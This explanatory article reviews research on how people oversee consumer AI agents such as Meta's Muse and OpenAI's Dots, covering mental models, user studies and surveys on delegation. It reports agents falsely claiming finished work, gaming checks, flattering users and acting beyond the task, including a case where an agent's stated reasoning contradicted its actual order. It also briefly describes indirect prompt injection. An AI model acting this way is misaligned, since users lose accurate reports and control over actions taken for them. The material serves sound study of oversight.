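# How users understand and oversee actions that AI agents take on their behalf

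## What overseeing an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions in software, such as clicking, sending or paying. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon only produces text, while an agent can open an airline's website, pick a fare, type in the passenger's name and buy the ticket, using the accounts of the person who asked. That person has delegated the task, which means they have given the agent the authority to carry it out, with some freedom over how. Oversight is everything they do to keep the agent's actions in line with what they want, from setting limits beforehand to watching, approving, correcting and checking. Trained operators do this kind of work in factories and cockpits, but with a consumer product it falls to the user, whether or not they have any training.

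### One errand, from request to report

Suppose a user asks an agent for a return flight to Lisbon over the second weekend of March, for under $600. OpenAI's *Computer using agent*, a 2025 account of an early model for operating a browser, describes the model as working in a loop. The model takes in a screenshot, reasons about the next step using earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats these steps until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

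The user knows what they typed and may get a short plan in reply, but they do not see how the agent has filled the gaps in their request. Before it can pick a fare, the agent needs to settle whether $600 includes a suitcase, whether the weekend starts on Friday night, and whether a nine-hour stop in Newark is acceptable. Unless it stops to ask, it will supply its own answers.

The agent then opens a travel site and reads the page. A user who is watching sees the same page but can't see which parts influenced the agent. Attackers may also have planted instructions for agents in text that a human visitor wouldn't notice, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Next, the agent chooses an action, such as sorting by price or trying another airport. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, and the product may show the user all of it, a summary, or nothing. The click itself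 is visible briefly if the user has the window open.

A booking can take dozens of these rounds, nearly all of them trivial. One may matter a great deal, such as ticking a filter that removes every morning departure, but it looks like the others on the screen.

At the payment page, the agent makes an approval request, a pause in which it asks the user to allow or refuse a specific action. The user sees an airline, some times and a price of $587, but not the forty fares the agent passed over. If they agree, the agent pays and sends a final report, a message telling the user what it did. They can check the price and dates against the airline's confirmation. To find out whether there was a better flight for $540 on a site the agent never opened, they would have to redo the search they had delegated.

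Some products also give the user a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, steps, stated reasons and screenshots. The user can review much of what the agent did afterward, but the trace doesn't include options the agent never loaded, such as other fares. The reasons in the trace are also only those the model wrote down, which may not be why it acted as it did.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

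Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. At first, only adults in the United States could use it, by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Albergotti (2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*) compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command.

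Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that has its own browser and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or buys something. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give, so they can let Muse read their mail but not send any. Muse can use stored passwords and card details without seeing them, and a second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. An audit trail, which Meta describes as complete, records what Muse has done and plans to do. Because the source is a launch announcement, it is better evidence of what Meta built Muse to do than of how well the protections work.

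More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, though. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in any way. The difference is presumably people who read or acted on something Muse had brought them unasked. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on Meta's earnings call, says chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that about a quarter of those who set Muse up use it daily. Among engaged users who bought things through it, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average.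 Most recently, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the EU on 7 December, with a ski weekend in the French Alps as its first example of something to book.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, arrived on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot then works on a cloud computer between conversations and brings results back for review. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, wrote that at launch a dot could connect to more than 4,000 apps and would ask before sensitive actions. From 28 October some American subscribers could text their dot, and the dot could text first. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to people paying $20 a month (the cheapest plan with access had been $100) and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European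 Economic Area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that a dot can browse, send email and make purchases, among other things, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, writes that both products can reach emails, logins and calendar events.

Forlini reports that since November, Dots have routed different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. This matters for oversight because two errands given to the same dot may run on different models, so a user may overestimate how well the dot's care on the first errand predicts its care on the second.

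Until recently, users had to be present for more of this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, users of Operator, the company's first browser agent, took over the browser to type in passwords and card numbers, and Operator was supposed to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email. Dots and Muse still request approval, but the requirement that users take over partway through a task is disappearing. For example, Muse can log in with stored credentials while its user is asleep.

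### Supervising instead of operating

Engineers dealt with a version of this long before language models. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people work with automated machinery, used the term supervisory control for cases where a person stops running a process directly and instead supervises an automated system that runs it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies his account to AI agents. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, all of which apply to the Lisbon errand.

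- **Plan.** The user works out what they want: the dates, the budget, and what would make a cheap flight not worth having.
- **Teach.** They put the plan into the system. With an AI agent this means writing the prompt and configuring access, for example by connecting an airline account.
- **Monitor.** They follow what the agent is doing, looking for signs that it has gone off course.
- **Intervene.** They pause, correct, take over from or stop the agent when it has.
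- **Learn.** They use the outcome to do better next time, perhaps by ruling out connections of more than three hours.

Planning and teaching depend on the user's mental model, their working picture of what the agent can do, how it does it and what it will do next. Someone who assumes the agent will check baggage fees has no reason to mention them. Monitoring depends more on trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. This is difficult mostly because reliability varies by task. An agent that never makes a mistake when unsubscribing from mailing lists may still misread the conditions of a fare. Users can also trust an agent more than its reliability warrants after a string of successes, a pattern that automation researchers call complacency and have studied in experiments for decades.

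The comparison with older automation has limits. Baum and colleagues point out that Sheridan had in mind physical systems under computer control, with a clear ground truth that the supervisor can check the machine against. With an autopilot, for example, the pilot enters an altitude as a number, the autopilot has only a few controls to move, and the altimeter shows whether it is holding the altitude.

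A booking agent gets its instructions in ordinary language, which is vague. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for an earlier product, advised against prompts such as “Check my email and handle everything.” That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with how companies sell agents. Meta invites people to bring Muse "big audacious goals", and part of the appeal of delegating is not having to spell everything out. The agent can also take many kinds of action, since a browser lets it do most of what a person can do online. And there is often no agreed right answer, since two sensible people with the same $600 would book different flights.

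Baum and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that helps explain why this makes supervision harder. Proximal reasons bear closely on a single action, such as braking now or sending a particular draft. Distal reasons are the broader plans and values behind the action. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to slow down or merge and still fail a driver who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent could find a flight that is under budget and on the right dates but lands at one in the morning before a wedding. Someone checking the agent's clicks one at a time would find no mistake.

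Baum and colleagues make this point as part of a larger argument that watching an agent cannot be the main form of oversight. Their running example is a "Secretary Agent" that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every item would use up the time the leader hoped to save, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss the one reply that revealed something confidential. They therefore think oversight is more useful before the agent starts and after it finishes, with the user deciding in advance which situations should make the agent stop and ask. The argument is philosophical and has no data on users. It is much stronger for an agent that runs all day in someone's inbox, as both Dots and Muse can, than for a single $587 payment, which a traveller can easily pause to check.

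Economists call a related difficulty the principal-agent problem: the person who acts (the agent) knows more than the person who delegated (the principal). A house seller, for example, cannot tell how hard the estate agent pushed for a better offer. The usual remedies are to specify what the agent may do, require reports and set constraints that make deviations detectable, and each has a counterpart in software. The theory fits less well where it assumes that the agent has its own interests, which the principal can align through incentives, because a language model gains nothing from a commission. Baum and colleagues therefore replace conflicting interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that the system may have inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what its principal asked for. That seems right about the software, but it leaves out the company behind it. Сизов reported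 that Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the commerce that passes through it. This gives Meta the kind of interest that the economists had in mind, though whether it will ever affect what Muse recommends is unknown.

A good human assistant also learns things nobody wrote down, such as that the boss hates early flights, and the boss can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues doubt that a principal can rely on either with an AI agent, and conclude that the principal has to make the wider purposes explicit in advance. Muse's memory partly addresses the first concern, since Meta says it retains details a person mentioned only once, like a friend's dietary restrictions. But the user's mental model of the agent then has to include what it has remembered about them.

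### Four forms of oversight work

Sheridan's functions describe what a supervisor ought to do. For what people actually do with AI agents, one of the few detailed accounts comes from three researchers at Microsoft. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents such as Claude Code and Cline to write and change code. They found at least four forms of oversight work:

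1. A priori control, which means configuring the agent and its limits before giving it a prompt.
2. Co-planning, in which the developer and the agent work out the approach together before the agent carries it out.
3. Real-time monitoring while the agent works.
4. Post hoc review of what it produced.

Earlier research concentrated on the third and fourth forms, treating oversight as reacting to an agent or inspecting its output. Dhanorkar and colleagues show that developers also put in work before the agent acts, and Baum and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the work should go there. The developers still watched the agent as well. The four forms follow the order of a task, from setup to checking. The next sections keep that order, with approval requests between watching and review.

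The interviewees were software developers rather than shoppers, and they were unusual even among developers. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because people at other firms were wary of discussing confidential work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers chose heavy users because such people were the most likely to know where agents fail. The researchers don't claim that their findings generalise or that the list is complete. The interviews are good evidence that these four kinds of work exist, but they don't show how often an ordinary Muse user does any of them.

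Even this group settled for what Dhanorkar and colleagues call efficient, not perfect, oversight. Reviewing code that an agent had written was hard, so some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers expect people with less accurate mental models to find oversight harder. That is plausible but not certain for shopping and email. A plane ticket is far easier to read than a thousand lines of unfamiliar code, but a traveller has no test suite for an itinerary and no colleague to review it before the payment goes through.

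## How people picture what an agent can do and has done

Dhanorkar and colleagues expected people with less accurate mental models to find oversight harder. Testing this requires specifying what an accurate model of an agent would contain. Researchers call a mental model sound if what it leads a person to expect is true. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) also distinguish models by depth in *Tell Me More?*, a study of a music recommender. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system, while someone with a structural model knows how and why it works, which starts to matter when something breaks.

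A person sending an agent to book the Lisbon flight needs to know what the agent can do, what it can see, what it is authorized to do, when it will stop and ask, and how it fails, but not how a language model works. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Apple arrived at a similar list in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, after reviewing nine existing agents and interviewing eight practitioners. Under mental models, they list the agent's capabilities, the interface it works in, the scope of its access and its risks.

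A user can be right about some of these and wrong about others. A traveller may know that the agent can read their calendar but wrongly assume that it will do so unprompted, so they don't mention the wedding on Saturday. They may correctly expect it to ask before paying but wrongly expect it to ask before accepting a nine-hour stop. Users' beliefs about failure probably come from ordinary software, where a failed step often produces an error message. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of what goes wrong between people and agents, points out that an agent can continue for several steps without revealing a failure, so that later actions build on the mistake.

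An agent's authority is hard to picture. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when deciding whether an agent may go ahead without asking again. The person may think of this boundary as one rule, but it could be an instruction included in the model's input on every turn, a sandbox (a closed-off area for running software) that may not cover a given file, or a habit the person has inferred from watching the agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares permission systems, has a category for those with no known enforcement beyond the agent's best effort to comply. A user who types "don't email anyone" and a user who disconnects their mailbox may both believe that the agent can't send email from their account, but only the second user is right. Mistakes about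 authority also seem to bother people more than poor results do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who had used a general-purpose agent objected to unauthorised actions rather than to incorrect output.

### Predicting the next step and recalling the last one

Asking people whether they understand an agent mostly measures their confidence. Researchers can learn more by stopping the agent and asking the user to predict its next action or say what it has just done. Prediction tests what the user believes about how the agent behaves in general, and recall tests whether they followed this run. A traveller might correctly predict that the agent will sort fares by price but not know that it applied a filter that removed every morning departure.

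Kulesza and colleagues worked out a way to score such answers. They gave people six scenarios, such as wanting a radio station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would work best. They also asked how many of the options each person could rule out, as a measure of confidence. The score is

c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + c₆k₆

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and k is the confidence, from 1 to 4. Scores therefore run from −24, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, to 24. A hesitant mistake costs one point and a confident one costs four. That weighting suits oversight, since a user who is unsure what the agent will do has a reason to look. One complication with AI agents is that the same request can produce different actions on different runs, so a single failed prediction proves little.

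In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), 14 employees of a technology company designed agents that could order from a coffee chain's website. The agents ran on the real site, logged in to an account with payment details. Two participants were mistaken about what their agent had put in the cart. One had chosen not to display the agent's actions on the webpage, and didn't realise that it had added four croissants. Another reached the checkout expecting one item and found four.

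In a study by Liang and colleagues, half of the 14 participants could not accurately recall what their agents had done, although the researchers describe the group as very attentive. They had to follow the webpage and a chat panel at the same time, and they missed small, fast actions such as adding an item to the cart. Seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, stuck, finished or waiting for them. One person mistook a text version of the page's structure for the agent's reasoning, and so gave a wrong account of the agent's earlier actions.

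In the other incident, the participant with the croissants asked for a large latte. The agent added a medium one, but its stated reasoning said that it had added a large. Reading that reasoning closely would have made the participant more confident that the order was right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. This participant saw too little in the croissant incident and was shown a false statement about the latte. The cart would have shown what was ordered in both cases, because it records the order independently of the agent's account.

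The participants built agents under time pressure by remotely controlling a researcher's screen, and they had to follow more debugging information than a shopper would normally get. A shopper would have less to keep track of but also less reason to watch the agent. The incidents are good evidence of how a person loses track of an agent, but they don't show how often this happens to customers buying coffee.

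### Newcomers to Operator and Manus in 2025

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested prediction more informally by watching 31 people in the United States use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent. Each spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer periodically asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next.

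People generally finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy, and liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the product and task. The researchers still identified five barriers.

One barrier was a mismatch between what the agents did and what people expected. Participants didn't know how much detail a prompt needed, and the researchers call the resulting guesswork "prompt gambling". Some typed only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long prompts because they thought they had only one chance to get it right. When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One participant said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job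 back at me."

The agents also asked for passwords before they had earned users' trust, yet failed to ask whether a traveller wanted one bed or two. They didn't adapt to how different people wanted to work with them. Some people wanted a partner to think with, others wanted a tool that would just do the task, and several wanted a pause or stop button. One participant asked for slides about bats, received a series of photographs with little text, and concluded that the agent had assumed they were an expert.

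Communication was another burden, because important steps were hard to find in the dense progress logs and people struggled to explain complicated flight preferences. Finally, the agents judged their own progress poorly. Operator kept repeating the same actions on slide-making sites it couldn't control, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Those who noticed the lack of progress blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. To someone who expects an error message when an agent fails, a frozen screen looks like the agent is still working.

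Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI folded Operator into the later ChatGPT agent, and Muse's stored credentials remove the handover that confused the people making slides. But because Dots and Muse work in the background, their users have fewer chances to notice a stall or correct a wrong idea of what the agent is doing. Shome and colleagues expect some of the barriers to shrink as people gain experience and models improve, but they expect users will still need to delegate, oversee, intervene and recover. That seems reasonable, though they had no comparison group using a chatbot, so they can't show which problems are specific to agents. Their error count covers two products in 2025 and isn't evidence about Muse or Dots.

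### A researcher playing the agent

Experimenters can't fully control a real agent's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a researcher in another room secretly played the part of the agent. Twenty Apple employees, who believed they were testing a basic browser agent, typed requests into a chat window and watched the cursor move as the researcher carried them out on a holiday-rental site or in an online shop.

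Each participant worked through six kinds of task. In one, the request was ambiguous, such as a trip to Springfield when the site listed several Springfields. In another, the "agent" got stuck in a loop looking for waterfront homes it couldn't find. In a third, it appeared to work normally but picked the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. Because the researchers planted that error, they knew exactly when a user's picture of the agent should have changed. But they used the tasks to draw out opinions and preferences, and did not report how many people caught the wrong dates.

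Participants thought that watching the agent would teach them what it could do. One explained that if they saw it scroll through a list of rentals, they would know it had looked at only six. They wouldn't learn that from a final message recommending a house. Yet participants generally agreed that in real life they wouldn't watch in full detail, because doing so would save them little time. Several added that errors could easily go unnoticed if they didn't watch. Users who do something else while the agent works, as agents are meant to allow, therefore lose one of the main ways of learning how it behaves.

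Participants were comfortable handing over work on websites they knew, but on unfamiliar ones they wanted to see each step, even when little was at stake. One gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time. Participants also wanted the agent to tell them whether it was unable to do something or not allowed to.

All 20 participants worked for the company running the study, had some prior exposure to agents, and may have wanted to be agreeable. A human also played the agent, which doesn't reproduce a real model's delays or its stranger mistakes. The study is much more useful for learning what people want to know about an agent than what they would notice.

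### Where agents departed from expectations

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of what it calls delegation failures, in which an agent doesn't carry out a task the way the user expected. Examples include changing files outside the task and claiming to have finished when it hasn't, but not simply being unable to solve a coding problem. These failures don't always mean the user misunderstood the agent, since someone who gives an explicit instruction has every reason to expect the agent to follow it.

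The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up an initial list of failure types from 120 hand-picked posts, then used a language model to search larger samples and found six more. The final list has 23 types in seven groups. They then ran a language-model classifier on the whole collection and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

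| Group | Number of types | What the agent does, for example | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | Runs on without progress, costs too much, stops early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | 4 | Ignores an instruction, departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | Reports actions it never took, misstates which tools it has | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | Goes beyond the task, acts without asking, asks needlessly | 15.7% |
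| Social norms | 4 | Sounds too certain, flatters, gives in against the evidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | 1 | Reveals data to people or tools that shouldn't have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | Passes a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

The reports involve every part of the mental model described earlier. One agent with a Gmail connection told its user that it couldn't email anyone, so even an agent's own account of its abilities can be wrong. Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports to 21%, while the share involving termination and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them longer tasks, which leave more room to waste time and money.

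These percentages describe complaints, not how often agents fail. People post about what annoys them, and most of the communities centred on coding or on running models. When checked against human judgements, about 95% of what the classifier flagged was correct, but it found only about two-thirds of what it should have flagged, so 6,623 is likely an undercount even for these posts.

The researchers surveyed 73 regular users of agents in July and August 2026. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific experience that amounted to a delegation failure, and all the accounts together covered 14 of the 23 types. Participants then read short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, covering five types each, and said whether the same thing had happened to them. For every type, at least one person said it had. Thirteen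 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Across the 23 types of failure, how often people recalled one unaided was essentially unrelated to how often they recognised it from a scenario (rank correlation −0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). How often a failure came up on Reddit was also essentially unrelated to how often people recognised it (0.03). Users who judge an agent by the failures that come to mind are therefore working from a poor sample, and so are companies that rely on unprompted complaints.

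Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more severe types as harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as most severe (4.24), followed by exposing information (4.14). They rated an agent misstating its tools (1.83) and asking for permission needlessly (1.93) as least severe. They rated several failures as both serious and hard to catch, including taking a consequential action without asking, handing too much power to other agents and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

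This result fits the croissant and latte examples, but the study collected opinions about written scenarios and didn't measure whether people would catch these failures in practice. Some participants may also have rated a failure as severe because it was hidden. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact position of any one type.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe, easier to notice and less of a reason to stop delegating than did people who only thought it plausible. The gap was 0.6 points for severity and 0.87 for willingness to delegate. Mittal and colleagues connect this to research on risk, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have experienced. They also suggest that experienced users already have practical remedies. One participant, who discarded an agent's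 changes and redid the fix themselves, rated the failure as only slightly serious and now reviews the changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Another possible explanation, which is less reassuring, is that people can report only the failures they noticed. If an agent leaks someone's data and they never find out, they will say it hasn't happened to them. The "experienced" group would then be mostly people who had been able to see the failure, and they would rate it as easier to notice even if experience had taught them nothing. There is a hint of this in the study, since people reported more experience with the types of failure rated as easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Only one of 14 raters reported an exposure of information, which may mean that such leaks are rare or that users seldom discover them. The sample also consisted of people who still use agents heavily,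 so people put off by a bad failure were probably missing.

The researchers then compared people's experience with academic attention and found that work on agents acting for users was, if anything, less developed for the failures people met most often (−0.46). Eleven of 17 raters had seen an agent keep running without making progress, a problem that has no agreed name yet. Information leaks, by contrast, have benchmarks, a workshop and a conference track. As Mittal and colleagues say, serious harms can justify attention even when few users report them. The bigger gap for Muse and Dots is in who took part, since 45% of those surveyed were software engineers and 32% were researchers. A shopper would recognise an agent that ignores an instruction, but the survey can't show how often this happens with flights and email.

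### Whether explanation or participation helps

If people often misunderstand agents, an obvious remedy is to explain how the agents work. A 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues tested this and is still useful, although its "agent" only chose songs. They gave 62 people a personalised internet radio service and a 15-minute lesson in using it. About half received a further 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar and where its descriptions of music came from. Everyone then used the service at home for several days.

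People who had the extra lesson had sounder mental models straight afterwards, and still did on the fifth day. Using the service did not significantly improve anyone's score, but it did affect confidence. On the first day, people without the lesson rated their certainty that they understood the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had it. By the fifth day the two groups were about equally certain, at 5.25 and 5.3, although those without the lesson still understood the system less well.

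The soundness of a person's model did not predict their satisfaction with the music. People whose models improved during the study were more likely to think their adjustments had been worth the effort, but that improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a short explanation can teach people how a system works than that knowing this improves their results.

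Teaching people about a current agent would be harder. A tutor could accurately describe the recommender's method, but one dot may run on different models for different errands. An explanation of permissions, stored credentials and approval rules would be more reliable than an explanation of how the agent will weigh a cheap fare against a long layover. Explanations can also encourage people to rely on a system too much, according to earlier research cited in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*.

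Designers can also change the system to fit the user. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) reports that a dialogue system had more successful conversations when it adapted to users' expectations. An agent could similarly ask for approval at the points where its user expects to be asked. Adapting to expectations can't correct a user's beliefs about what the agent has already done.

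People might also understand an agent better if they helped to make it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent their preferences about home energy. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's, and refined the agent where it had misrepresented them. The person and the agent then separately answered questions on five new scenarios.

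Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, though, some agents took their person's side every time and others almost never did. The agents never answered that they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, as people sometimes did, and they gave strong opinions more often. In every clear disagreement about slowing down electric-car charging when renewable generation was low, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents relied on general values, while the people were thinking about needing the car in an emergency.

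Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had tested their agents on a few cases and fixed most of the failures they saw, so they left the interview having watched the agent succeed. They may also have taken flattering, general statements as personal insight, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. And they may have felt attached to something they had helped to build. Some changed their minds to match the agent. One had wanted a discounted tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day they used energy, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. After the agent said such households might find it hard to shift their use, the participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

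The interpretation is plausible, but the study had no group whose agents came ready-made, so it can't show that taking part caused the overtrust. People might have been just as pleased with an agent someone else had configured. People's views on unfamiliar energy tariffs also shift from week to week, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in their own views. Fell acknowledges this and puts more weight on patterns that appeared across all the agents, which no single participant could see.

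Kulesza and colleagues taught people about the system, whereas Fell's participants mostly gave the system information about themselves, as a Muse user does when Muse stores a friend's dietary restrictions in its memory. Telling an agent more may improve its choices without helping the user predict where those choices will go wrong. Neither study gave people much chance to check their understanding. Kulesza and colleagues didn't tell participants which of their test answers were correct, and Fell's participants rated their agents without seeing how they had handled the new scenarios. Neither experiment tried explaining an agent and then having people predict its actions on unfamiliar tasks and see the outcome each time. Doing so might correct both their understanding and their confidence.

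## Choosing what to delegate and setting limits before the agent starts

Users who don't understand an agent well can still limit the damage it does. Before it starts, they choose its task, which accounts it can reach, how much it can spend and which actions are off limits. Some products also let them read a plan first. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did a lot of this preparation. Each choice prevents some errors but has a drawback for the user, usually extra time or less convenience.

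### Which tasks people hand over

Keeping a task back is the only limit that rules out every mistake an agent could make with it, but the user then has to do the work. Surveys suggest that many people would keep payment to themselves. In November 2026 Signicat, a Norwegian company that verifies people's identities online, published a survey of consumers in nine European countries. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI buy things for them. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查* (2026), adds that only 19% of respondents would trust AI with a low-value purchase and 8% with a high-value one. It also reports that 39% wanted to keep the final say over payment and 32% wanted to be able to interrupt or overrule the AI.

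Signicat has a commercial interest in the results of its own survey. It argues that shops need a way to link each agent to a verified person and to keep a record of consent, which is close to what it sells. The 4,050 respondents had all applied for a financial product in the past year, so they aren't a cross-section of Europeans.

Other surveys also find that few people would give up final approval, though the numbers vary with the question. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*, covers an Accenture survey in which about one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 32% would let an agent choose a product within limits such as a budget, as long as they approved it before payment. Practical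 Ecommerce reports on a February 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,500 American adults, in which 27% of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers. Respondents were more open to an agent that repeated their earlier purchases than to one that picked something new.

Payment companies' figures need particular care. Visa found that 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, and that 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. Wahba (2026) gives the same 23% in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, but this is probably Visa's number and not a second finding. When Ecommpay, another payments company, surveyed Europeans, only 7.6% said a trusted brand behind the technology would give them confidence. The most persuasive feature was an agent that asked before buying (37.1%), followed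 by easy refunds (29.8%) and spending limits (25.5%). The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't strictly conflict, but Ecommpay's are a reason not to read Visa's 61% as evidence that a familiar brand is enough to earn trust.

Shopping behavior over the 2026 Black Friday weekend fits the cautious answers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe handled over the same period a year earlier. Distrust is one possible reason for the low share. Others are that many people enjoy shopping and that, as Stripe's head of economic research pointed out, the technology was three months old.

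### Regret after a successful task

The surveys focus on money, but people can also mind what an agent does when no money is involved. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five tasks: finding a tuition deadline, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a two-day schedule and checking which version of an assignment to submit. The researchers used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated it on several 1-to-5 scales.

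Students wanted the agent to ask first more for the email than for any other task, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 2.85 or less. They also trusted it least with the email, at 3.10 compared with at least 3.80 elsewhere. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what they would have authorised.

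The agent hadn't broken any limit the students had set, though. The task was to draft and send the email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, so some of the lost trust may have come from its quality. Quality is less likely to explain the reaction to the schedule, which scored 4.30 for success. Eight of the 20 students were still surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

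High stakes alone didn't produce the same reaction. The researchers designed the assignment check as the riskiest task, since a student could hand in the wrong version, but the wish for approval averaged only 2.40. In that task the agent recommended a file and left the submission to the student, whereas an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause. Still, someone deciding what to delegate has reason to consider whether an action can be undone and who else will see it, as well as how much it costs. Sending a complaint to a landlord, for example, may need more thought than buying a $60 jacket with free returns.

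The students discovered this limit only after the agent had crossed it. A user who thinks of the limit beforehand can split the task so that the agent drafts the email and the user sends it. This prevents the regret and takes perhaps a minute, but the user has to be available to send the email.

### Accounts and spending caps

Disconnecting an account works even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) describes people who went further by giving the agent made-up data, running it on a second device with fewer permissions, or refusing to use it for sensitive business documents.

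These precautions make the agent less useful. On the Lisbon errand, an agent without access to the calendar wouldn't know about a wedding on Saturday, and a made-up date of birth could leave the traveller with a ticket they can't use. Read-only access, which Muse offers for email, is often a good compromise. The agent can then find a confirmation number but can't reply to anyone. But it can still see everything in the inbox.

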